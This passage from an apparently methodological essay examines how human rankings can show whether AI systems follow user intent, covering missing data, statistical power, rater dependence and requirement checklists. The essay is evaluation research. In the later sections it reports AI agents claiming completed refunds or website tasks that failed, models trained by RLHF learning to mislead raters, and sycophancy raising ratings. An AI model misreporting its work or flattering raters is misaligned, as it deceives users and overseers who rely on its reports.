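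| Treatment of errors | Conversations kept | Lead of the individually adapted model over the pooled one, in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 8,460 | 4.04 |
| Adjust for any error | 8,460 | 2.91 |
| Adjust separately for first-reply and later errors | 8,460 | 1.46 |
| Remove the failed conversations | 7,908 | 0.90 |
| Remove all four conversations if any failed | 7,408 | 0.68 |
| Remove everyone who met an error | 6,384 | 0.41 |

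All six treatments put the four models in the same order, and Kirk and colleagues rightly describe their main findings as robust. The individually adapted model's lead over the second-place model is much less secure. It was statistically significant with the separate adjustment, which the researchers chose for their main analysis, but was under one point after any of the three kinds of removal. The margin of error for each model's difference from the baseline was about 1.4 points, so the lead would probably not have been significant in those versions.

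Rankings showed a similar pattern. When the researchers ignored errors, the individually adapted model's odds of coming first were about 15% higher than the pooled model's. After removals, they were 5% to 8% higher.

Ignoring the errors counts a shortage of hardware against a model, which makes little sense if the aim is to find out which model gives better replies. Removing everyone who met an error discards a quarter of the participants and may also bias the result, because people who wrote more messages had more chances to meet an error. A few errors occurred because a conversation had reached its maximum length, and people may talk longest to the models they like. The separate adjustment keeps everyone and allows for the much greater harm of a failed first reply, so it seems reasonable, though it relies on a statistical model to estimate that harm correctly.

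A company choosing a chatbot may also want to measure failures, because a system that returns nothing hasn't done what the user meant. The researcher can report each system's failure rate alongside a ranking of the replies that arrived, and let readers decide how much reliability matters to them.

### Raters who leave and raters the researcher removes

In *ProactBench*, Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots act on needs that users imply but don't state. To check their AI judge, they asked people to grade 60 replies as pass, partial or fail. Although these were grades rather than rankings, the same kinds of gap occur in both.

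Of the 25 workers who opened the study, 16 graded all 17 replies in their set, two graded only some, and seven graded none. The two partial sets added three grades, for a total of 275. The researchers then removed one worker's 17 grades, leaving 258.

The 258 grades were spread unevenly. Forty-five replies had three or more, five had two, nine had one and one had none, although an even spread would have given every reply at least four. Harfi and colleagues compared the majority's grade with the AI judge's only for the 45 replies with at least three grades, and the two matched on 29 of them (64%). The 64% therefore leaves out a quarter of the sample. If the other 15 replies had also received enough grades, the match rate could have been anywhere from 48%, if none of them matched, to 73%, if all of them did.

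The gap left by the removed worker is different because the researchers created it in response to the worker's answers. They had decided in advance to exclude anyone whose grades agreed with the AI judge hardly more than chance would predict. Since the study was testing whether people agree with the judge, this rule can only make the judge look better. The effect was small. Harfi and colleagues report that, across individual grades, a weighted kappa between people and the judge rose from 0.48 to 0.50. Checking whether workers graded repeated items consistently would have been a fairer test of carelessness.

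### Forcing a complete ranking

A researcher can require participants to give every output a different rank, as Pang and colleagues did in *CAST*. This rule would have prevented both problems in the dinner example. P1, P3 and P4 would have had to rank C, and its mean rank would have stayed at 2.50.

Requiring people to rank every output, like any ban on ties, may make some of the places arbitrary. P5 might have named only B and C because A and D seemed equally unsuitable. Forcing people to order such outputs also makes raters appear to agree less than they do.

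Forcing participants to rank every option may also hide their most important judgment. P1's complete ranking puts C third but doesn't show that P1 would never send it.

Allowing ties solves part of the problem, but the researcher then has to decide what a tie means. Turner and colleagues explain that some software treats a tie as a true order that the study failed to record, so it adds up the probabilities of every order the tie could stand for. Their own package treats a tie as a real result. This is often better for judgments of intent, since two invitations can do what someone wanted equally well.

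Studies with a small set of outputs should probably require an answer about each one but let participants give ties, mark outputs they consider unusable, and report any that failed to load. The researcher then knows why an output has no rank of its own. With large sets, people would have to sort many outputs they barely remember, so a balanced design or a request for the top few is likely to give more trustworthy answers than a forced ranking.

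If gaps remain, researchers can fill them at random many times and see how often the winner changes. *PLMIX* (2016), a package for analysing rankings, includes a function that fills gaps by drawing the unranked items at random, with probabilities the researcher sets. Another function deletes places from complete rankings to test how well a method copes with gaps. In one demonstration with four items, this second function left 30% of the rankings with only a first choice and 29% with only the top two. Neither function can show why real participants left items out.

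### What a study should report about its gaps

A study should report how many people started, how many finished and how many the researcher removed, as *ProactBench* does. It should also report how many people ranked each system, because a single total can hide that half the group skipped one. For each kind of gap, it should give the reason, or say that the reason is unknown, and state how the researcher handled the gap and whether they chose that method before seeing the results.

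A study should also report the result under at least one other reasonable treatment of the missing places, as *PRISM-X* does. If the study is small enough, the researcher can give the full range of results that the missing places allow. For the second dinner example, this note would be enough: "Three of the six colleagues left out C and told us they would never send it. We placed it last in their rankings, which puts it third overall. If we average only the places it received, it ties with A for first."

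## What a small group of participants can show

Even with no missing data, the six colleagues' rankings are limited evidence of how other people would rank the invitations. Four of the six put invitation A above B, but most of a different six might have put B above A.

### The sign test

The *sign test* compares two systems by counting how many people ranked each one higher. It leaves out anyone who tied them, and the ranks of other systems don't affect it. If the two were equally good, each person's choice would be like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the people did, in either direction.

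If five participants each chose between two systems by flipping a coin, all five would choose the same system with probability 2/32, or 0.0625. This is the p-value of a two-sided sign test when all five agree, so a study with five participants cannot reach the usual 5% threshold with this test. Six participants who all agree give a p-value of 2/64, or about 0.031.

In the dinner study, four of the six participants preferred A, which gives a p-value of about 0.69 but doesn't show that A and B are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the share of similar people who would prefer A runs from 22% to 96%, so the result is compatible with a large majority preferring either one. Even if all six had preferred A, the interval would have extended down to 54%.

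Four systems form six pairs, and a researcher who tests all of them has six chances of a false alarm. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.05/6, or 0.0083. Seven unanimous people give a p-value of 0.016 and eight give 0.0078, so the smallest group that can meet the corrected threshold is eight people who all agree.

All six colleagues ranked A above D and B above D, but neither result is statistically significant at the corrected threshold. The Friedman test indicated that the rankings were unlikely to be random, but with only six people, this follow-up test can't establish a difference between any two invitations.

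Larger groups can tolerate some dissent.

| People | Majority needed for one planned comparison | Majority needed when testing six pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 6 | 6 | Impossible |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 10 | 11 |
| 18 | 14 | 15 |
| 24 | 18 | 19 |

A researcher who cares mainly about one comparison should say so before collecting the rankings, since that comparison then needs no correction.

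### How many people it takes to find a difference

*Power* is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If a share p of people truly prefer A, the sign test needs about

n = (0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

people. The 0.98 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If 70% of people prefer A, the formula gives about 47 people. If 60% do, it gives about 194, because halving the distance from an even split roughly quadruples the number.

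| Share who truly prefer A | People needed for 80% power | Chance that 12 people give a significant result for A |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | About 194 | 8% |
| 70% | About 47 | 25% |
| 80% | About 20 | 56% |
| 90% | About 12 | 89% |

The formula gives 10 for the last row, but it is inaccurate for such small groups, so the 12 comes from exact probabilities.

Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. With 12 people, a preference is statistically significant only if at least 10 of them (83%) share it. If 70% of the population prefers A, every significant result for A will overstate that share by at least 13 percentage points.

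*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses a slightly simpler formula to calculate how many votes real comparisons would need. The data included 34 pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 votes, excluding ties. In the median pair, about 82% of voters preferred the same model, and 26 votes would give 90% power. But six pairs were within ten percentage points of an even split, and a typical one of these would need about 500 votes. Such close contests were about as common for generated images (14% of pairs) and much more common for generated code (41%).

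Lee recommends collecting 30 to 100 votes as a pilot and using the result to estimate how many the full study needs. In one worked example, 56% of 50 pilot votes go to one model, which implies a full study of about 731 votes. That estimate is very rough because a pilot of 50 has a margin of error of 14 percentage points. The true share could be 70%, which would need only 66 votes, or exactly 50%, which would mean neither model is preferred overall. Lee's other recommendation, which is easier to follow, is that researchers should say when a study was too small to detect a plausible difference instead of treating the systems as equal.

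Researchers can do a similar calculation for full rankings. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) tested methods for improving how well language models infer what people are thinking. The researchers calculated that the Friedman test would need about 37 people for four systems, or 30 for five, to detect weak agreement (a Kendall's W of 0.10). They recruited 50 people for each of two groups and found no strong, consistent preferences. That result is informative because a study of this size would probably have detected even a fairly weak shared preference. By the same method, a study with six people ranking four systems would reach 80% power only if the underlying W were about 0.6.

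### Why 30 rankings can be worth ten

If the six colleagues rank the systems at each of five steps, the study has 30 rankings, but they aren't independent. If P6 likes a warm tone and system C writes warmly, P6 will probably favour C at every step, and P6's fifth ranking will add little to the first four.

The size of the problem depends on the *within-person correlation*, ρ, which is 0 if two rankings by the same person are no more alike than rankings by two different people, and 1 if each person always gives the same ranking. If n people each make k rankings, the data carry about as much information as

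n × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent rankings. This follows from a standard formula for the variance of an average, which Lee also uses. With a correlation of 0.5, the 30 rankings are worth 30/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 10. That is better than six, so the extra steps weren't wasted. But however many steps the colleagues completed, the total could never exceed 6/0.5, or 12.

The 360 rankings in *CAST* came from 18 people, who made 20 each. If the correlation between rankings by the same person were 0.1, the 360 rankings would provide about as much information as 360/(1 + 19 × 0.1), or 124, independent rankings. If it were 0.3, they would provide about as much as 54. Both correlations are only illustrative, because Pang and colleagues don't report the actual one.

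CAST's lead doesn't depend on the exact number of independent rankings. It received 63.3% of first places, while three equally good methods would get 33.3% each. With 124 independent rankings, the margin of error is about 8.5 points. With only 18, it would be about 22 points, and the low end of CAST's range would still be above 40%. Pang and colleagues cautiously call the results "descriptive summaries of repeated judgments by the same 18 participants".

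The simplest way to avoid overcounting is to reduce each person's rankings to one result and run the test on those results. In *GUIDE*, the 239 comparisons came from 12 designers. Eight favoured the version of the tool they had trained, one favoured the original and three were evenly split. The sign test drops the three ties and gives a p-value of 0.039 for eight out of nine. The evidence for the trained version is significant, but much weaker than one might expect from 239 comparisons. The same caution applies to the 20 students who each ranked their attempts at ten pictures.

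### Resampling by participant

Reducing each person to one result discards information about how consistent they were. *Resampling by participant*, a form of the bootstrap, keeps that information. For the dinner study, a computer draws six people at random from the original six, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. Each time it draws a person, it includes all their rankings, which preserves the dependence between rankings by the same person. It then recalculates the result and repeats the process thousands of times.

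A's mean rank is 0.33 places better than B's. A is still ahead in 68% of all possible resamples of the six participants, B is ahead in 23%, and they tie in the rest. The middle 95% of the results range from B leading by 0.83 places to A leading by 1.33. Intervals from so few people tend to be too narrow, and resampling can't add opinions that none of the six held.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured what happens when researchers ignore who gave which answer. They used existing sets of human judgments to simulate comparisons between two models, randomly altering some of one model's answers. In one set, 123 people had each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 judgments, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the researchers sampled new raters for each conversation,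 and 0.045 when they sampled raters and kept each rater's answers together.

The effect was larger for a set of social media comments that raters had judged in batches of 20. The simulated study needed 500 judgments to find a significant difference in accuracy when Pandita and colleagues ignored the batches, and 2,500 when they took them into account. These were judgments of safety and offensiveness rather than rankings, so the exact numbers won't carry over, but the dependence has the same cause.

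### People and instructions

The six colleagues all judged invitations written from one instruction. With a thousand colleagues, the study could show very precisely which system people prefer for that dinner invitation, but it would reveal almost nothing about birthday cards or complaint letters. Applying the result to other tasks would require more instructions. Applying it to other people would still require more participants, because if P1 alone ranked the systems for a thousand different instructions, the study would only show which system suits P1.

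A *mixed-effects model* handles both. For a comparison of A and B, it could take the form

log-odds that person j puts A above B for instruction i = β + u_j + v_i.

Here β is A's average advantage, u_j is how much more or less person j favours A than average, and v_i is how much instruction i shifts A's advantage. The model treats the people and instructions in the study as samples from larger populations, so the uncertainty about β reflects how few there are of each.

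When every person judges every instruction, the variance of the estimated average is roughly

(variance between people / people) + (variance between instructions / instructions) + (remaining variance / rankings).

Suppose differences between people account for 20% of the variance in rankings, differences between instructions for another 20%, and everything else for 60%. A study in which 60 people judge the same instruction and a study in which six people judge the same ten instructions both produce 60 rankings. If a single ranking has a variance of 1, the average ranking has a variance of 0.21 in the first study and 0.06 in the second. The first study's variance is higher because it uses only one instruction. Raising the number of instructions in the second study from ten to 100 would lower its variance only to 0.04, because most of the remaining variance comes from having only six people.

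A mixed-effects model can't make up for a tiny group, because six people are too few to estimate reliably how much people vary. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) used such a model to compare two ways of querying a database, with ten people using each. It reported only about 47% power to detect a difference of the size observed, and reaching 80% would have required about 21 people per group. Both estimates may be optimistic, since small studies tend to overstate the differences they find.

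### How many raters and items recent studies recommend

The recommended numbers vary widely, largely because the studies have different goals.

*PainterBench* (2026), which tests how creatively AI models draw, aims to tell drawings apart by their average rating. The number of ratings per drawing depends on ρ₁, the correlation between two people's ratings of the same drawing. For the averages to reach a reliability of 0.75, where 1 is perfect, the study needs

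k = 3(1 − ρ₁)/ρ₁

ratings, rounded up. In an earlier set of drawings, the correlation for creativity was 0.39, so five ratings would have been enough. The formula treats all disagreement as error, which suits a shared standard of quality but not a study of what individual users wanted.

*Generative Action Tell-Tales* (Thomas et al., 2025) concludes that its ratings of generated videos are reliable because their standard deviation stabilizes after nine or ten raters. A stable standard deviation shows how much raters differ, but the average rating can still be imprecise. With ten raters and a standard deviation of 1 point, the average has a margin of error of about 0.7 points.

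Ordering many systems takes more people. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) compared systems that read text aloud in Indian languages and measured how closely rankings from smaller groups of raters matched the full leaderboard. The order became stable (a Spearman correlation of at least 0.95) with 100 to 200 raters, or about 100 when there were seven systems, though scores for neighbouring systems were still uncertain. With the number of raters fixed at 200, adding sentences beyond a certain number made the scores more precise but hardly changed the order. The comparison somewhat overstates how stable the rankings are, because the full leaderboard included the smaller groups' votes.

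Pandita and colleagues recommend that researchers consider collecting more than the usual three to five judgments per item. Two earlier studies by members of the same team also found that adding raters per item often helped more than adding items, though this depends on the measure. For the social media comments, measures based on the most common answer worked best with one judgment per comment and as many comments as possible, but measures that compared the whole spread of opinion benefited from more raters per comment. A ranking study of how users differ is closer to the second case.

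A study with few raters can still report its results responsibly. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) had nine people make 300 comparisons between texts from 13 sources, an average of fewer than four per pair of sources. It describes the results as a coarse check and tells readers to treat models ranked next to each other as comparable rather than strictly ordered.

### How large studies usually are

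Studies in human-computer interaction are often about the size of the smallest ones above. *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine, 2016) examined all 465 papers from the 2014 edition of CHI, the field's main conference. Of these, 423 included a study with participants, and the most common number of participants was 12. That number has changed little in at least one area. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026) covers 48 papers on tools that let people work with charts through a language model. About half included a user study, with a median of 12 participants.

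Other kinds of research use far more people. *A Systematic Survey of Empirical User Studies of Unintentional Information Disclosure* (2025) reviewed studies of how people accidentally reveal private information, and found a median of 390 participants in experiments and 393 in surveys.

Researchers seldom calculate in advance how many participants they need. Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Small, Medium, Large?*, cite a count in which only five of 519 experimental papers at CHI used a power analysis. They also cite their own earlier review of security studies with software developers. Of the 20 studies that reported enough detail to check, none had adequate power to detect small effects, and 11 lacked it even for large ones.

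### The case for small studies

Caine argues that no sample is "too small" in itself. Each extra participant adds some value, but less as the group grows, so no particular size suddenly makes a study valid. A reviewer can reasonably object that a study is too small to support a particular claim, but not that 12 participants are inherently too few. Caine also warns against choosing 12 because everyone else does.

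Ranking studies can work with fewer participants because each person compares all the systems, so differences in how strictly people judge obscure the comparison less. A study using ratings needs about 128 people to detect what researchers call a medium effect (half a standard deviation) if each person rates only one of two systems. If everyone rates both systems and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.5, about 34 people are enough.

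Small groups can also detect large differences. If 90% of people prefer A, 12 participants will usually show it. Whether a small group is enough also depends on the measure. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) tested whether people work better with an artificial agent that also communicates implicitly. For the number of errors in the difficult version of the task, 25 participants would have clearly supported the hypothesis only 41% of the time. For how efficient the interaction seemed, a similarly small sample would have done so about 90% of the time. However, researchers rarely know in advance that a difference will be large, and a small study that finds a large difference may be exaggerating it.

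Sometimes few people are qualified to do the ranking. In *Visual Prompting with Iterative Refinement for Design Critique Generation*, Duan, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) asked design experts to rank three sets of comments on the same app screen, one written by human designers, one by a new AI system and one by an older AI system. The human comments had a mean rank of 1.7, the new system's 2.0 and the older system's 2.3. A hundred untrained people might give a more precise answer, but many of them couldn't tell whether a criticism of a layout was correct. The experts preferred the new system's comments to the older system's only 58% of the time, and confirming a preference that slight would take about 300 independent judgments, even from experts. Caine reports that when participants are hard to find, researchers are usually advised to publish the number a power analysis calls for, the number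 they could get, and the reason for the gap.

Small studies are also practical when researchers want to watch people work. Most of the visualization studies combined observation with an interview and a questionnaire, which would be expensive with 400 people. A single case can show that something happens, though not how often. The participant who gave up on a beach bar after seeing a picture of it showed that an output can change what someone wants. Without interviews, even a large set of rankings might have missed this.

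### Twelve people in each group

In *Automating Multi-View Quality Assessment of 3D Annotation Layouts*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model to judge how well text labels are arranged around a 3D object. They then recruited 24 people through a university forum and split them into two groups of 12. One group ranked three layouts for each of ten objects without seeing the model's rankings. The other group saw the model's rankings and corrected any they disagreed with.

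In the first group, people ranked the layouts in exactly the same order as the model in 80.8% of 120 rankings. Random orders would match 16.7% of the time. People and the model agreed on 92.8% of all pairs of layouts.

Twelve participants are enough to support this result. The overall rate of 80.8% means 97 exact matches, and each person could have at most ten, so at least ten of the 12 must have matched the model on two or more objects. Someone ranking at random would do that only about half the time. Even in this worst case, the sign test gives a p-value of about 0.04, and the actual evidence is probably much stronger.

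The ten objects limit the result more than the 12 people do. Yang and colleagues chose five objects whose layouts differed a lot in quality and five whose layouts were closer. But for every object, they made one of the three layouts by randomly disturbing another, which probably made the worst one easy to spot. Agreement between people and the model might be lower for three competent layouts. The participants were also all between 19 and 34.

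The comparison between the two groups is much weaker. People who saw the model's rankings left them unchanged in 87.5% of cases, compared with 80.8% exact agreement among people who ranked from scratch. Seeing the model's order may have swayed those who saw it, but the 6.7-point difference wouldn't be significant even if all 240 rankings were independent. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take about 460 independent rankings per group. A smaller study could instead have everyone do both tasks with different objects, so that each person's own rankings provided the comparison.

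## Whether a high rank means the intent was followed

Suppose system A gets the best mean rank in a study, and the researchers conclude that it follows users' intent better than its competitors. Their argument has four premises:

1. Participants know what the user wanted.
2. They rank the outputs only by how well each one does it.
3. They can see whether an output does it.
4. Other people would rank the systems in a similar order for other requests.

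Even if all four premises hold, they support only the conclusion that A follows the user's intent better than B, C and D do, and A could still follow it badly.

### Knowing what the user wanted

First-person raters usually know the intent, while outside raters know only what is in the instruction and any notes. But even first-person raters can change their standards as they go. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) covers three studies of people checking an AI agent's work and lists users' changing criteria for a correct answer among the difficulties. Someone whose criteria change halfway through four outputs may judge the last two more strictly than the first two. Reading all the outputs before ranking any should help.

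### Length, flattery and other attractions

In *PRISM-X*, participants tended to choose longer replies. Each extra 100 characters in a model's first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a participant choosing it as their favourite. The conversations hadn't diverged at that point, so participants couldn't have made a reply longer by talking more to a model they already liked.

A hundred characters is a big difference for these replies, which averaged 355 characters for the two models trained on participants' judgments, 306 for the off-the-shelf baseline and 262 for the model with a written description of the participant. Taken at face value, a factor of 1.57 per hundred characters means that 49 extra characters would multiply the odds by about 1.25 (1.57^0.49). The odds were actually 1.46 times the baseline's for the individually adapted model and 1.31 times for the model trained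 on pooled judgments. For the model with the written description, 44 fewer characters would multiply the odds by 0.82, and the actual figure was 0.80.

That calculation is rough, but Kirk and colleagues also adjusted for length statistically. The differences between the models shrank. The individually adapted model kept a significant lead over the baseline on all three measures. The model trained on pooled judgments lost more of its lead, and the one with the written description no longer did significantly worse than the baseline in choices and rankings.

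Ratings were also higher for more sycophantic replies. An AI grader scored the models' replies from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, which includes flattery and excessive agreement. With length held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. The increase was larger for specific, tailored content (4.88 points) and smaller for attempts to act like a friend (1.11 points). Whether a model took clear positions made no difference.

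These results are associations, since Kirk and colleagues didn't test whether adding padding or compliments to a reply made people like it better. A reply may be longer because it includes more of what the person wanted, and tailored content is often part of following the intent. Participants also ranked by preference, so the results don't show how much length or flattery would matter if participants had been asked about intent. The results are still a reason to report the length of each system's outputs and to check whether the ranking changes after adjusting for it.

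Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons in which 102 researchers judged AI answers to scientific questions. Longer answers were no more likely to win, and if anything were slightly less likely to.

Asking people why they chose an output may not reveal what influenced them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, praised its accuracy.

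These people were judging answers to strangers' questions, and they might have remembered their choices better if the questions had been their own. Some of their explanations also fitted the original choice, so they hadn't forgotten it entirely. Still, an explanation written after ranking is weak evidence of what decided it. It is more useful to have people write down what they want before they rank.

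### Failures that are hard to see

People are good at spotting plainly visible failures. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tested this with 900 pairs of images. In one pair, the prompt called for an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct picture showed a cockroach, and the other showed a cat, a more typical animal, but got the branch wrong.

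Six people judged which image better matched each prompt. The majority chose the correct image in 91% of pairs about animals, 86% about people and 82% about objects. PickScore, the scoring model trained on people's choices between images, was correct in 31% to 34%. People can therefore choose the correct image over a more familiar one when they are asked to judge the match to the prompt and the mistake is visible.

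Code is much harder to judge by looking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants could reread the full requirements at any time, and the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

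They left 43 of 71 such defects unresolved. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, so time was a better indicator than confidence of whether they had resolved it.

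The researchers planted these defects, so the figures don't measure how often real AI code contains them. But *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports that 99.1% of 116 surveyed developers had at least once accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Only 25.0% said they read every line before running it.

Neither study involved ranking. Someone who ranks four programs has to look for defects in all four, which takes longer. On the other hand, comparing programs can expose mistakes, because if two give different answers for the same input, at least one is usually wrong. But the participant has to run the programs to see these differences, and the comparison would not reveal a mistake that all four share.

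Raters can't always tell from the output whether a system did what the user asked. For example, a customer-service agent can say that it has processed a refund when it hasn't. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 conversations between AI agents and simulated customers. They compared the ratings with checks of whether the agent had completed the task, based largely on the state of the database afterwards. The agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations rated as satisfying and in 57.3% of all the conversations, so those rated as satisfying were no more likely to have succeeded than the sample as a whole.

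The researchers chose the sample to cover a range of cases, so the failure rate isn't typical. They found the problem was less extreme in mathematics tutoring, where 38.7% of the conversations people rated 8 or higher out of 10 were incorrect.

The order of the systems can still be right. Bodhwani and colleagues used an AI judge that read both the conversations and the agents' actions. It ranked 25 versions of AI agents in nearly the same order as the checks did, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates were less than 10 percentage points apart, it favoured the worse one 31% of the time. They also tried a judge that saw only the conversations. Overall, 40.2% of conversations had failed, compared with 32.7% of those this second judge rated as satisfying and 20.0% of those the first judge accepted.

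Participants in a ranking study need to see what a system did to judge whether it followed the user's intent. In *PersonaCUABench*, simulated users judged 56% of failed website tasks to be done when the agent reported back, and 27% after they saw what had changed on the site. In some of that 27%, the agent may have stopped because the user asked it to.

Citations raise a similar difficulty, because a reader has to open the source to see whether it supports the claim. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users of AI search tools favoured answers with more citations, and that irrelevant citations helped almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). By contrast, Hou and colleagues found that researchers preferred answers with fewer citations spread over more sources. In a second, smaller data set, experts also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.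 Expertise may therefore help readers judge citations, though a mismatch with the reference list is easier to spot than a source that doesn't support the claim.

Developers who train systems on human judgments can unintentionally make failures harder to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that this training increased people's approval of a model's outputs but barely improved their correctness. People misjudged 31.3% of its programs before the training and 45.7% afterwards. Newer models may behave differently, but the training still rewards convincing mistakes whenever raters can't tell them from correct answers.

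### Other prompts and other people

A ranking based on one set of prompts may not hold for another. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected about 100,000 human judgments of four image generators, using two sets of about 1,000 prompts each. One set drew on existing collections, and the other covered specific skills, such as counting and writing text in an image. People judged how well the images matched the prompts by giving an overall score, marking individual words, answering questions about the image or comparing two images side by side.

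The generator SDXL had the best average on all three scoring methods with the first set of prompts, and Muse did with the second. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second on two of the three methods with the first set but last on all three with the second. The ranking also depended on the scoring method. With the first set, Imagen was worst by overall score, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 was worst when people answered questions about the images.

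Some of this instability was due to chance. When Wiles and colleagues tested for significance, SDXL and Muse performed about equally well on the first set, and Muse was rarely worse than any other generator on either set. When they kept only the prompts on which raters agreed, the different ways of asking raters conflicted less, but those prompts may have been easier.

Nobody in the *Gecko* comparison needed the pictures. A study that draws conclusions about intent should take its requests from people who want the results. Having more people judge the same prompts wouldn't make up for the lack of such requests.

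Kirk and colleagues had better evidence on this point because their participants wrote their own prompts. The advantage of the two models trained on human judgments didn't differ significantly across the four kinds of conversation, even though the training data didn't cover one of them, emotional wellbeing. Their results are about preference, but they show that a ranking can hold across fairly different requests.

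### First place among failures

Now suppose that the premises hold. The colleagues' instruction for the dinner invitation made five requirements, and the four invitations met them as follows.

| Requirement | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the right date and time | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ask about dietary requirements | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Give the right address | No | No | No | No |
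| Use fewer than 80 words | No | No | No | No |
| Keep the leaving present secret | No | No | No | No |
| Requirements met | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

P1's ranking of A, B, C, D fits this table. A is the best of the four, but nobody could send it, because it gives guests the wrong address and reveals what the present is. P1 could have given the same ranking if A had met all five requirements, B and C four each, and D three.

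Adding participants wouldn't show whether A followed the user's intent well enough. If a thousand people all ranked A first, the researcher could be very confident that it did better than B, C and D, but all four might still have done poorly.

Real systems can also rank first and still fail often. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) added five instructions that a program can check, such as a maximum line length, to each of a large set of programming tasks. The best of 31 language models followed all five in 46.75% of the everyday tasks and did worse on contest problems. Newer models would probably do better, but the chance of following every instruction falls quickly as instructions are added. A model with an independent 86% chance of following each instruction would follow all five only 47% of the time, since 0.86^5 is 0.47.

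### Checking requirements one at a time

The alternative is to check whether each output meets each requirement before comparing the outputs. Wen, Niu and colleagues (March 2026) built *IF-RewardBench*, a test for AI judges, this way. It contains 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 requirements each, and about seven responses to each instruction. When a program couldn't check a requirement, two students independently judged whether each response met it, and an inspector settled disagreements.

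The researchers preferred one response to another only if it met every requirement that the other met and at least one more. In the dinner example, this rule ranks A above B, C and D, and ranks both B and C above D. It doesn't rank B against C, because each meets a requirement that the other misses. P1 ranked B above C, perhaps because guests need to know the time more than the host needs to know their diets.

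Counting the requirements each output meets would order more pairs, but it would treat every requirement as equally important. An invitation that omits the address could then win by meeting three minor requirements.

Wen and colleagues also tried to keep taste from affecting the comparisons. All the responses to a given instruction came from the same language model, so they were less likely to differ in style. Two people then reviewed each preference and rejected unclear cases, including pairs that differed significantly in style, format or writing quality. Wen and colleagues kept the 71.2% that both reviewers accepted.

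A study that compares systems can use the same checks, but it can't copy the whole design. Its outputs have to come from different models, and removing every pair that differs in style might leave few comparisons.

People also make mistakes when checking requirements. When new people repeated the checks, they scored 0.92 out of 1 for identifying requirements that a response had met, but only 0.74 for those it had broken. The ranking based on their checks had a Kendall's tau of 0.755 with the reference ranking. Requirements about style or social situations were also harder for AI judges than those about numbers or format.

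All nine general-purpose AI judges that Wen and colleagues tested both ways ranked responses more accurately when they checked requirements one by one than when they compared whole responses. GLM-4.6's score, for example, rose from 0.270 to 0.422. The study didn't make the same comparison for people.

### What a list of requirements misses

A list of requirements covers only what its writer thought to include. *RubricCraft* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a "Total" column on one sheet of a sales workbook, with the other sheets left unchanged. A sensible list has three requirements: the column exists, the totals are correct and no other sheet has changed. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in the same numbers. Both meet all three requirements, but if the user later corrects a sales figure, only the formulas will update the total.

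The gap in the list is hard to notice without comparing the two attempts, as participants in a ranking study do. A user who plans to keep editing the workbook would rank the attempt with formulas first, even if they had never thought to ask for formulas. But the two columns look identical until the user clicks on a cell, so the ranking would reflect the difference only if the user looked closely.

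Researchers can add unstated requirements to a list themselves. For *EverydayBench* (2026), at least three people agreed on what each user would reasonably expect, such as cold-weather advice for someone moving from Florida to Minnesota. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tests agents on similar expectations, such as checking that a backup exists before deleting something. Its researchers acknowledge that the requirements reflect their own perspectives and may not suit users of other ages or cultures.

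This works for expectations that most people share, but not for one person's particular wishes. For example, someone working only from the briefs in the design study by Hegemann and colleagues couldn't have listed every feature the participants wanted.

P6 ranked C first, although by the table above C is worse than A because it gets the date wrong. P6 may have mainly wanted a warm tone, in which case the ranking reflects a part of P6's intent that the five requirements leave out. But P6 may also have overlooked the date, and we can't tell which from the ranking alone.

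### Using rankings and checks together

A study can collect both rankings and evidence of whether the intent was followed. Participants would write down their requirements before seeing any outputs and mark the essential ones. They would then rank the outputs by how well each did what they had wanted, and the researchers would separately check each output against the requirements.

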